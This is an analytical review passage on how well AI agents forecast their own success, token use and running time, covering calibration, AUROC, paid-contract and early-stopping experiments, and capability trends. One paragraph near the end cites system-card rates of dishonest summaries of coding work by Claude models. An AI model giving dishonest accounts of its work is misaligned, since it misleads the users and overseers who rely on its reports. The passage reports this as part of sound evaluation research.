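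Small biases cost very little, though. Suppose an agent is offered many jobs, with true chances of success spread evenly between 0% and 100%. It gains $1 for each success, loses $1 for each failure, and accepts only jobs it forecasts at above 50%. Perfect forecasts would earn it an average of 25 cents per job offered. If all its forecasts are too high by $\mu$ (0.1 for 10 points), it also accepts jobs with true chances between $0.5-\mu$ and 0.5, and its average earnings fall by $\mu^2$ dollars per job offered. A bias of 10 points costs one cent, one of 30 points costs nine cents, and one of 50 points costs all 25. Overconfidence of 30 points or more, which is common among agents, is expensive in this example, but removing the last few points of bias would save almost nothing.

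### Good rankings and bad levels

The three imaginary agents used earlier to compare scoring methods each completed five of ten tasks. Agent A forecast 90% every time, Agent B forecast 90% on its successes and 70% on its failures, and Agent C always forecast 50%. Suppose each task pays $1 for success and costs $2 for failure, so an agent accepts a task only if it forecasts a chance of success above about 67%. A and B accept every task and lose $5 each, while C declines every task and breaks even.

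Calibrating A's forecasts would lower them all to 50%, which would save the $5 but earn nothing. Calibrating B's would turn its 90% into 100% and its 70% into 0%, so B would accept only the five tasks it can do and earn $5. Calibration keeps an agent from taking on a whole class of work that loses money, but it doesn't help the agent pick the good jobs out of a mixed set unless its forecasts are already higher for those jobs.

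*Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) reports a real case of good ranking and poor calibration. Whenever the agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked to finish a command-line task, a small outside model called Jev judged whether the work was complete and could tell the agent to check it again. Jev also advised the agent at other points, such as after repeated failed commands. Acting on Jev's forecasts should have much the same effect as acting on self-forecasts, even though they came from a separate model.

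Vats tested Jev's judgment separately on 53 requests to finish, taken from runs made without its advice. Jev ranked them fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78. But it put their average chance of being complete at only 50%, while 87% of the runs passed, and it would have advised another check in 29 of the 53. In live use on 21 tasks, with three attempts at each, Jev's advice raised the cost per attempt by 19% and left the agent's success rate unchanged at 73%.

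Recalibrating Jev would have prevented many needless checks but couldn't have gained much else. Of the runs that Jev rated below 50%, 79% passed. A control that gave advice at random, at the same moments and about as often as Jev had in earlier trials, added no measurable cost and had a similar success rate. The experiment had only 21 tasks and could have missed a difference of about 10 points in success rate, so the evidence about cost is stronger than the evidence about success.

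### Paid contracts

Barkan and colleagues tested whether overconfidence costs an agent money. They offered models a series of contracts to write Python functions, each paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and received the result, which stayed in the conversation for later decisions. If it declined, it got no feedback.

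Half the contracts were for solvable tasks, which every model had completed earlier, and half were for tasks that no model had completed. Each series had nine contracts, and the 512 series covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted or declined every contract would make nothing on average, while one that accepted only the solvable tasks would average 50 cents per contract offered.

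The instructions told the models to maximize profit, warned that some contracts were very challenging, and said that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts somewhat and its acceptance rate sharply. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half of the contracts, which was the right share, and its profits had risen.

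Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, so it hadn't become better at recognizing which tasks it could do. It earned more because it began choosing contracts using a ranking it could already produce. Suppose 70% of the contracts in the half a model rates most solvable are in fact solvable. The model makes nothing if it accepts every contract, but 20 cents per contract offered if it accepts only that half. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end of the series, though their AUROC rose only slightly.

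The models' choices closely matched their forecasts. For each model and each running total of money won or lost, Barkan and colleagues found the forecast cutoff that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These cutoffs accounted for nearly all the decisions. Every model was averse to risk, since its cutoff for an even bet was above 50%. This caution offset part of the models' overconfidence. The cutoffs also explain how a modest fall in Sonnet's forecasts could cause it to accept far fewer contracts, since many of its forecasts must have been close to the cutoff.

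This evidence suggests that the models lost money because their forecasts were too high, not because they decided badly given those forecasts. However, each model wrote its forecast just before its decision in the same short reply, so it may have chosen a decision to match the forecast. A model that decides without stating a forecast could behave differently. The tasks were also either within every model's ability or beyond all of them, so the feasible ones may have been easier to identify than in ordinary work.

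### Giving a model the right forecast

A more direct test is to give the same model a better forecast and see whether it decides better. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, first in a game where one of three boxes held a prize. The model could pick a box at once or look inside one first, but each look shrank the prize. If a look reduces the prize to 80%, for example, the model should pick a box only when it is more than 80% sure the prize is inside.

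The model followed the best strategy in 23% of games when it wasn't told how likely each box was to hold the prize, and in 94% when the prompt included those probabilities. Its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the maximum of 0.649. The probabilities made little difference when the model's private reasoning was switched off. The model could evidently use a good forecast if it was allowed to reason. However, these forecasts were about the boxes, not about the model, and the model could not have worked them out itself.

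In the second test, which used a self-forecast, the model could answer a trivia question from memory or look it up first. Searching improved its accuracy but reduced the reward for a correct answer. When the model looked up every question, it got 58% right. If a search halves the reward, searching is worth as much as a 29% chance of answering correctly from memory, so the model should search only when its chance from memory is below 29%. Ding and colleagues asked the model for its confidence, corrected the figure using its record on other questions, and put the result in the prompt. The correction reduced the calibration error from 0.62 to 0.03.

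The average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. With or without the correction, the model did better than it would have by always searching (0.213) or never searching (0.226), so it already had some sense of when to search. The correction lowered forecasts that were far too high but didn't improve their ranking, which may be why such a large improvement in calibration raised the reward so little.

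A model also needs a sensible threshold for acting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make predictions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then either act on them or pass them to a person. They gave the models an accuracy figure for each case and estimated how high it had to be before a model was more likely to act than not. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. The models' confidence in their own accuracy didn't explain such differences. Mixtral 8x7B, for instance, was highly overconfident but passed most decisions to a person.

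The researchers then told the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as asking a person. With this information and more reasoning, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. A small Qwen model trained on worked examples of the cost calculation chose correctly in nearly every case, including on a kind of task it hadn't trained on. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the trained model made up its own, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The decision rule was easy to teach, and the remaining errors came from the missing forecast.

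### Stopping a run that will fail

An agent that has started a task can use a forecast to stop early. *BAGEN* estimates what this would save by treating each recorded run as if it had ended when the model first forecast that success was impossible.

Early stopping would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were smallest for Claude Opus 4.7 and largest for GPT-5.2, which also raised the most false alarms.

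The models made these savings even though they usually rated failing runs feasible until late. This was partly because a single declaration of infeasibility stops a run, even if the model would have reversed it a turn later. Much of the saving also came from the simulated warehouse, where the researchers had set the targets so that half the runs would fail, and four of the five models saved more than 70%. On question answering, runs were so short that three of the five models saved nothing.

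Software repairs are closest to the work people now give to agents. On these tasks, the models saved between 7% and 51% of the tokens on failed runs, with no false alarms. This result is promising but probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers tested only a sample of the points in these long runs. Asking for a forecast after every turn would give the model more chances to stop a run that was going to succeed. The forecasts would also use tokens, which these savings don't account for.

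Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 40 of them fail. If stopping early saves half the cost of the failures but loses three successes, it saves $20, so it is worthwhile only if each success is worth less than about $7. Few people would accept that trade for software repairs that would otherwise take an engineer a day each, but some might for routine searches.

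The agent must also forecast whether its current attempt will succeed. As *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out, recognizing that a task is hard helps in deciding whether to attempt it or which model to use. But if only the current attempt is failing, the agent should start again rather than give up.

A good forecast is of little use without a good response to it. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained an outside model to predict when agents would fail, and it did so with an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Some interventions rescued failing runs, but others derailed runs that would have succeeded. If a share $f$ of runs would fail without help, and interventions rescue a share $r$ of those but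 derail a share $d$ of the rest, the success rate changes by

$$fr - (1-f)d$$

In a trial on simulated household tasks, a small Qwen model failed 89% of the time. Interventions rescued about 12% of the failures and derailed about 56% of the successes, so the formula gives a gain of about 4 or 5 points. On easier question-answering tasks, the same kind of intervention cut the success rate of another model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to below 40%. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect predictions of failure would have added only 4 to 8 points.

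Stopping a run that was going to fail avoids this problem, because there is no success to lose. But a model might not use this option. In Vats's experiment, Jev and the other advisers could end a run they thought hopeless, but none ever did. All 15 attempts at one task involving the computer game *Doom* continued until they hit a time or spending limit.

### When trying is cheap

An agent often doesn't need to know whether it will succeed, because it can try and see. Suppose an attempt costs $1, and a success saves $50 of an engineer's time. The attempt is worth making if the chance of success is above 2%, so an agent that forecasts 77% when its true chance is 22% still makes the right choice. If it can make fresh attempts with the same chance each time, it will need about 4.5 attempts on average, costing less than $5.

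Attempting a task instead of relying on an advance forecast works only when something reliably detects failure and a failed attempt does no damage. Automatic tests often catch a faulty patch before anyone uses it, but an agent can't undo an email sent to the wrong customer. Where there is no reliable test, the decision to release finished work depends on the agent's own estimate of how likely the work is to be correct, and those estimates are often too high. When attempts take little time or compute, the importance of accuracy therefore shifts from the advance forecast to this later estimate.

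Agents can also correct a plan as they go. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to forecast running times, and also told them to work for set periods ranging from just over a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock while they worked, so they didn't have to know in advance how long anything would take.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in forecasting running time | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |
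| Typical error in working for a requested time | 1.77 times | 1.18 times | 2.86 times |
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 39% | 63% | 4% |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | 5.0 times | 12.1 times | 1.9 times |

Astra followed the requests far more closely than Fable did, although its forecasts were slightly worse. Feedback during the work can evidently make up for a poor forecast if the agent uses it. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a question, Fable thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock and answered after 15 minutes.

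However, working for the right length of time doesn't necessarily improve the result. The researchers read 49 of Astra's on-time runs on agentic tasks. In 11, the agent was still changing its result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14, it had apparently finished and was sleeping until the time was up. On nearly two thirds of tasks, each agent scored the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest.

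The requested working time sometimes mattered. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. Someone had to choose between these times before the work began, and that choice required a forecast of how long the task takes to do well, which a clock can't provide.

### Optimism in people's plans

Optimistic forecasts might help people if an early target made them work faster. The study of tax returns by Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald offers an indirect test. The median forecast of people expecting a refund was to file 27.6 days before the deadline, and everyone else's was 16.9 days. The two groups actually filed 15.2 and 12.9 days before it, respectively, according to a 2005 review reproduced in *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2008). The forecasts differed by nearly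 11 days but the filing dates by only about two, so most of the extra optimism did not lead to earlier filing. People expecting a refund may also have filed those two days earlier because they wanted the money, not because they had forecast an earlier date.

Planning a task in detail may help more than setting an early target. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment in which making concrete plans removed the bias by getting people to finish sooner, without making their forecasts later.

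Brunnermeier and colleagues propose a different benefit of optimism, the pleasure of believing that little work is left. In their model, a person does a job over two periods. The discomfort of working rises with the square of the hours worked in each period, so splitting the job evenly is least painful. But the person also enjoys or dreads the future in advance, and optimism reduces the dread.

Suppose someone knows of six hours of work to do over two days, and six more hours will turn up on the second day. A realist expects this and works six hours each day. An optimist who expects only two more hours plans for eight, works four on the first day and then has to work eight on the second. If each day's discomfort is half the square of the hours worked, the total is 36 for the realist and 40 for the optimist. On the first day, though, the optimist expects a total of only 16. In the simplest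 version of the model, which ignores memories of past effort, this degree of optimism gives the highest average well-being over the two days.

A little optimism always helps in this model. Someone who expects 5.8 more hours works 5.9 hours on the first day and 6.1 on the second. This raises the real discomfort by only 0.01 but lowers the discomfort expected at the start by about 1.2. In the earlier example of an agent choosing jobs, the harm also grows with the square of the error, so a small bias did almost no harm.

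The model shows that optimism could do more good than harm, but not that it usually does. It leaves out missed deadlines that let other people down, and it measures well-being rather than the quality of the work. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe an experiment by Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) in which people had three weeks to complete three proofreading exercises. Those with a deadline each week spread the work better, found more errors and earned more than those with a single deadline at the end. This suggests that leaving work until late can make the results worse, though ordinary procrastination could explain the difference without optimism. In the model, the benefit of optimism comes entirely from pleasant anticipation, which is no reason to want optimistic forecasts from an agent planning work for someone else.

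### Decisions that depend on the forecast

Different planning decisions need different things from a forecast.

| Decision | What the forecast must get right | When an error does little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a job or pass it on | Whether the chance of success is above the threshold | Failure is cheap and easy to detect |
| Choose among jobs that pay the same | Which has the best chance | All the forecasts are too high by the same amount |
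| Stop a run | Whether this attempt will fail, while much of the budget remains | Runs are short |
| Release finished work | Whether the work contains a fault | A reliable test will catch it |
| Promise a date or a price | The likely amount and how far it could vary | The other party will accept changes |

Accurate self-forecasts matter most when an agent or a person must commit before getting any feedback, and when a failure does serious damage or goes unnoticed. A contractor quoting a fixed price and an agent deciding whether to run a command that could delete a customer's data are both in this position. High stakes alone don't make accuracy important. If a disaster would be a thousand times as bad as success is good, the agent should act only when its chance of success is above about 99.9%, so it should hand the decision over whether its true chance is 60% or 95%. Overconfidence does harm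 in such cases only if it is extreme, but agents do sometimes forecast 99% or 100%.

When the limit is fixed, forecasting too low usually does more harm than forecasting too high, and agents do it more often for tokens than for time. An agent that promises to finish in 15 minutes and takes six has wasted time its user had set aside, or lost a job it could have done in time. But an agent that sets its token budget too low may run out before finishing, after most of the money has been spent.

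Forecasts that are accurate on average are enough to budget for a large batch of jobs, but choosing which jobs to assign, or which runs to stop, requires forecasts that distinguish likely successes from likely failures.

The evidence that overconfidence itself leads to poor choices comes mainly from short tasks, such as writing one function. Barkan and colleagues suggest repeating their contract experiment with jobs that take many steps. A bad decision to start such a job wastes more resources, but the agent also has more chances to notice trouble and stop. Giving some agents a corrected forecast and leaving others with their own would show which effect is larger.

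## Whether more capable agents forecast themselves better

Agent A, from the earlier comparison of scoring methods, always forecast a 90% chance of success but completed only half its tasks, so it was overconfident by 40 percentage points. A later version that completes 88% of such tasks and still always forecasts 90% is overconfident by only 2 points. The later version completes many more tasks, but its forecasts are no better at indicating which ones it will fail.

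| Success rate | Forecast | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | always 90% | 40 points | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 70% | always 90% | 20 points | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 88% | always 90% | 2 points | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 97% | always 90% | −7 points | 0.03 | 0.5 |

The Brier score improves as the success rate rises, and at a 97% success rate the agent even appears underconfident. Only the AUROC shows that the forecasting has not changed. A smaller gap between the forecasts and the success rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything about itself, though it does make the forecasts safer for users to take at face value.

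### Small and large models on the same tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a large open-weight model, GLM-5.2, with Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, two models small enough to run on a consumer device. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen with further training on command-line work. Each model read the description of a command-line task and estimated its chance of success five times, and the researchers averaged the estimates. The model then attempted the task 32 times. All three models had the same question and harness.

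| | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, 100 easier tasks | 42% | 55% | 73% |
| Average forecast | 80% | 77% | 86% |
| Overconfidence | 38 points | 22 points | 13 points |
| Success rate, 89 harder tasks | 22% | 32% | 62% |
| Average forecast | 63% | 56% | 77% |
| Overconfidence | 41 points | 24 points | 15 points |

GLM, the most capable model, was the least overconfident because it succeeded more often, not because its forecasts were more cautious. On the easier tasks, its forecasts were 6 points higher than Qwen's, but its success rate was 31 points higher.

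The Brier scores on those tasks were about 0.40 for Qwen, 0.30 for Tmax and 0.21 for GLM. If each model had given its own average forecast for every task, the scores would have been 0.39, 0.30 and 0.21. Varying the forecasts from task to task therefore did almost nothing to improve the scores. The variation may still have contained some information, since helpful and unhelpful differences can cancel out in a Brier score. An AUROC would settle the matter, but Suvarna and colleagues do not report one.

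On one task, called token-auth-websocket, Qwen and GLM both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM completed it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

All three models did lower their forecasts for the harder tasks, by nearly as much as their success rates fell. Qwen's average forecast dropped by 17 points and its success rate by 20. Even a small model can evidently tell that one set of tasks is harder than another, but it doesn't have a good idea of how high its forecasts should be.

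Tmax and Qwen differ only in the further training. On the easier tasks, that training raised the success rate by 13 points and lowered the average forecast by 3, so most of the fall in overconfidence came from the higher success rate. Hathidara instead rewarded a small agent for accurate confidence. Its early forecasts improved while its success rate stayed at about 20%. A larger agent, with 14 billion parameters, gave a similar result when he pooled all the steps. An agent can apparently improve at either the task or forecasting with little or no improvement in the other.

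### Trends within model families

In the Python experiment by Barkan and colleagues, overconfidence fell and AUROC rose with capability only among the Claude models. Capability here means a model's average score on four tests of general ability.

The Claude models' overconfidence could have fallen just because they completed more tasks. One of the four ability tests was BigCodeBench, which also supplied the tasks for the forecasts. A model with a higher ability score would therefore tend to complete more of those tasks, which would reduce its overconfidence even if its forecasts stayed the same. The rise in AUROC is better evidence of improvement, but most Claude models still trailed several Llama and GPT models, so they may be catching up.

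The experiment with paid contracts removes the effect, because every model could complete exactly half of its tasks. A perfect forecaster's predictions would have averaged 50%. Every model's predictions averaged more than that, even after seeing the results of earlier contracts. More capable models tended to learn more from those results, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Claude Sonnet model. With experience, discrimination improved somewhat for most models but got worse for several of the smaller ones.

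On the longer software repairs, the models that completed more tasks typically weren't better at predicting which ones they would complete. Together, the three experiments give only mixed support to the idea that more capable models forecast their own success better. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several generations have since replaced them, so a trend that appeared in only one model family might now appear in others.

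Blandfort and Pawar tested newer models, though mostly on predictions of their own conduct rather than their success. They compared Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with six smaller models. The three frontier models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but their predictions about themselves were hardly more accurate than the smaller models' (a difference in correlation of 0.02, well within the margin of error).

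Something similar could happen with forecasts of success. A more capable model may have more information about which tasks are hard for language models, and that alone would improve its forecasts. For most users this would be good enough, since a correct forecast is equally useful whatever its source. But these forecasts would fail where a new model's abilities differ from those of the models described in its training data.

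### Forecasts of tokens and time

In *BAGEN*, the agent that completed the most tasks was often not the best at forecasting its token use. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate on search questions, 76%, but only 23% of its predicted ranges contained the true token count, compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On software repairs, Opus again succeeded most often, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at judging whether a run could still succeed, and GPT-5.2's ranges contained the true count most often.

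*BAGEN* reports a correlation of about 0.35 between success and forecasting, but uses this figure for different pairs of measures. In the introduction, it is the correlation between the success rate and the share of ranges that contained the true amount. In a later section, it is the correlation between the success rate and the accuracy of judgments about feasibility. The paper also gives the same figure for the relation between the two forecasting skills.

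The published results for each model give somewhat different values.

| Correlation between | From the published results | Without Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and correct ranges | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| Success rate and feasibility judgments | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Correct ranges and feasibility judgments | 0.33 | not calculated |

The two correlations with the success rate are based on 15 combinations of model and environment, not the 20 that *BAGEN* states, because the simulated warehouse has no success rate. They also depend heavily on Qwen3-235B, which had the lowest success rate in all three of the other environments and made mostly poor forecasts. Without it, the correlations vanish or turn slightly negative, so greater success did not go with better forecasts among the other four models. Twelve combinations are too few, however, to establish a negative relation.

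*BAGEN* also reports that weaker models were more optimistic about how many tokens they still needed. This may partly be another version of the always-90% effect. Qwen took 63 turns on an average software repair, while Opus took 12. If both always predicted that they would finish within ten more turns, Qwen would underestimate by far more, only because its repairs take longer.

Forecasts of running time can also seem to improve without the agent forecasting any better. GPT-6 Astra overestimated its running time by less than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but both had a median forecast of 15 minutes, and Astra's runs lasted longer.

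### Scores that agents give their finished work

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to rewrite a program from scratch and score their own work. The true score was the percentage of hidden tests that the program passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 percentage points, and their scores had little to do with how well each program worked. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving a score in the mid-90s to a program that passed fewer than half the tests. But Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

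Opus 4.8's forecasting habits would be enough to make Opus 5 look like the first modest model in the series, because Opus 5's programs score much higher. Opus 4.8's programs passed 65% of the tests on average, and it overestimated its scores by an average of 20 points, so it gave itself about 85 on average. Opus 5's programs passed about 97%. A model that always gave itself 85 would overrate itself by 20 points with Opus 4.8's results and underrate itself by 12 with Opus 5's. Opus 5 gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

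Opus 5 lowered its estimate of its own score to around 70 when its attempt to rewrite the PHP programming language went badly, and Sol did the same. The true scores for the two attempts were 7 and 14.5, so Opus 5 still greatly overestimated its score on its worst work.

The models also answered different questions. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to print a score before they stopped working, "estimated from your own sense of effort", which they could have read as asking how hard they had tried. Opus 5 and Sol received a new message after they finished, asking "How well did you do?" A model that gets this question after finishing may take it as a sign that something is wrong with its work. Sol still overrated itself, so the new question alone doesn't make every model modest, but it could have lowered both models' scores. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko present the comparison as a preliminary study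 and don't state how many runs it includes. Asking Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both questions would separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the question.

Other recent results don't settle whether frontier models have become cautious. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too cautious about the small research experiments in Kanke's study, but all 14 models that Cole and colleagues tested were overconfident about their work on engineering tasks selected for difficulty.

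System cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, provide some related evidence. According to the website Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This large improvement in honesty should make an agent's final report more useful, but the rate doesn't measure forecasting. An agent that sincerely believes its faulty patch works isn't being dishonest, so the rate could fall to zero without the agent's estimates becoming more accurate.

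The clearest sign that capability helps comes from another part of Suvarna and colleagues' study, in which all three models judged the same 32 finished attempts by Qwen at each task. Each model read the records of the attempts, scored them, and picked the highest-scoring one. Since the attempts were the same, no model could appear to be a better judge just because its own work was better.

| Who picked the attempt | Picks that had succeeded, easier tasks | Picks that had succeeded, harder tasks |
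|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54% | 36% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 37% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65% | 44% |
| Perfect choice | 85% | 56% |

GLM was clearly the best judge of Qwen's work, and it was also good at judging its own. On its own attempts at the easier tasks, GLM achieved 74% of the possible gain over a random choice, while the small models achieved about 31%. Its lead was much narrower on the harder tasks, where it achieved 52% and the small models achieved 44% and 47%.

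Telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task is harder than telling easy tasks from hard ones, and Qwen often couldn't do it. On the mlflow-register task, it rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes, although only one had succeeded. Its advance forecast of 18% was much closer to the actual success rate. But picking the best of 32 attempts is a different skill from estimating the chance that it works, and the comparison involves only one large model. The comparison gives good reason to expect more capable agents to review finished attempts better, but less reason to expect them to make better forecasts before they start.

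### Skill and self-assessment in people

Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that unskilled people overrate themselves the most. People who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humor, grammar and logic were at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning proposed that recognizing a good answer takes much the same knowledge as producing one, so people who lack that knowledge can't see their mistakes. GLM's success as a judge fits this explanation.

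However, the same pattern can appear when skilled and unskilled people know equally little about themselves. Suppose everyone places themselves at the 62nd percentile. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, will overrate themselves by about 50 points, and the top quarter, who average about the 88th, will underrate themselves by about 26. The always-90% agent shows the same effect across successive versions of a model, because its forecast stays fixed while its skill changes.

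Luck adds to the effect. People with the lowest scores on a test are partly those who had a bad day, so their ability is on average closer to the middle than their scores suggest. If $r$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability, then in a simple model

$$E[\text{ability} \mid \text{score}] = \text{average} + r\,(\text{score} - \text{average})$$

With $r = 0.5$, people who score 20 points below average are only 10 points below average in ability. Even if they judged their ability perfectly, they would seem to overrate themselves by 10 points. People who score 20 points above average would seem to underrate themselves by the same amount.

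Krueger and Mueller argued in 2002 that this regression towards the average, together with most people's belief that they are better than average, could explain the finding. Sorting people by one test and comparing their self-assessments with their results on another can remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of everyone giving similar answers. Burson, Larrick and Klayman reported in 2006 that on difficult tasks the best performers judged their rank less accurately than the worst performers did. People tend to rank themselves low when a task feels hard, which happens to be accurate for those who do badly.

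It is therefore unclear how much skill improves people's knowledge of their own skill. To estimate their percentile rank, people also need to know how well others did, which they don't need to know to forecast when they will finish an essay. Barkan and colleagues point to evidence that a small fraction of people are well calibrated, and suggest comparing models with them. But that evidence comes from research on predicting world events, where the skill being studied is forecasting itself.

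Language models show the pattern that Kruger and Dunning described. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about code in 37 programming languages. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overrated their performance, while GPT-4o rated itself more accurately. By one measure, which compares a model's confidence across questions, the strongest models could be underconfident. Luck distorts these results less than it does results from people, because a model can answer enough questions for luck to average out. But the same pattern would appear if all six models were about equally confident and differed only in their success rates.

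### A fairer comparison

The wording of the question and the harness are the easiest things to hold fixed, and the harness can greatly affect how often an agent succeeds. Qwen3.5-9B completed 43% of the easier command-line tasks in Suvarna and colleagues' main harness, but only 25% in another, OpenHands. The question asking for its forecast didn't mention the harness. With the same average forecast of 80%, Qwen would be overconfident by 37 points in the main harness and 55 in OpenHands. A good test would describe the harness to the agent before asking for a forecast, since an agent can't forecast well without knowing what tools it will have.

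Researchers comparing agents of different capability can't easily hold both task difficulty and success rate fixed. On the same tasks, the more capable agent will succeed more often. To match the success rates, the researchers must give it harder tasks. A thorough study would therefore compare the agents both on the same tasks and at the same success rate.

When every agent attempts the same tasks, AUROC avoids the always-90% effect but can mislead in the opposite direction. For example, an agent might attempt 100 tasks, 20 of which are plainly beyond it. It forecasts a 20% chance of success on each of those 20 and fails them all. It forecasts 90% on each of the other 80 and fails ten of them because of faults it couldn't foresee. Its AUROC is 0.83. A better version learns to do the 20 hard tasks, rightly forecasts 90% for everything, and still fails the same ten. Its AUROC is 0.5 because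 the set no longer contains tasks that are plainly beyond it, even though its forecasts are perfectly calibrated and it can still recognize such tasks as well as before.

Researchers could avoid this by having each agent attempt many tasks several times, then choosing a set for each agent with a success rate of about 50%. The set should include tasks the agent sometimes completes, not only those it always completes or always fails, because the extremes are the easiest to recognize. Researchers should also use separate attempts to choose the tasks and to score the forecasts. Otherwise some tasks will enter the set because of lucky or unlucky attempts, just as some people score in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day.

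The contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered came close to this design, but the same tasks were solvable for every model, so an agent could do well just by knowing what language models in general can do. Choosing the tasks separately for each agent would also test what it knows about its own abilities. Each agent could forecast the other agents' success too, which would help separate self-knowledge from general knowledge. A more capable agent that forecasts every agent's success better knows more about tasks, but its advantage must be greatest when it forecasts its own success to show that it also knows more about itself.

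Part of this wouldn't require new runs, because Suvarna and colleagues already have the forecasts and 32 attempts by each of three models at 189 tasks. They could calculate an AUROC for each model and compare the models again on sets of tasks with equal success rates. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the results would indicate how much of GLM's lower overconfidence remains when all three models succeed equally often.
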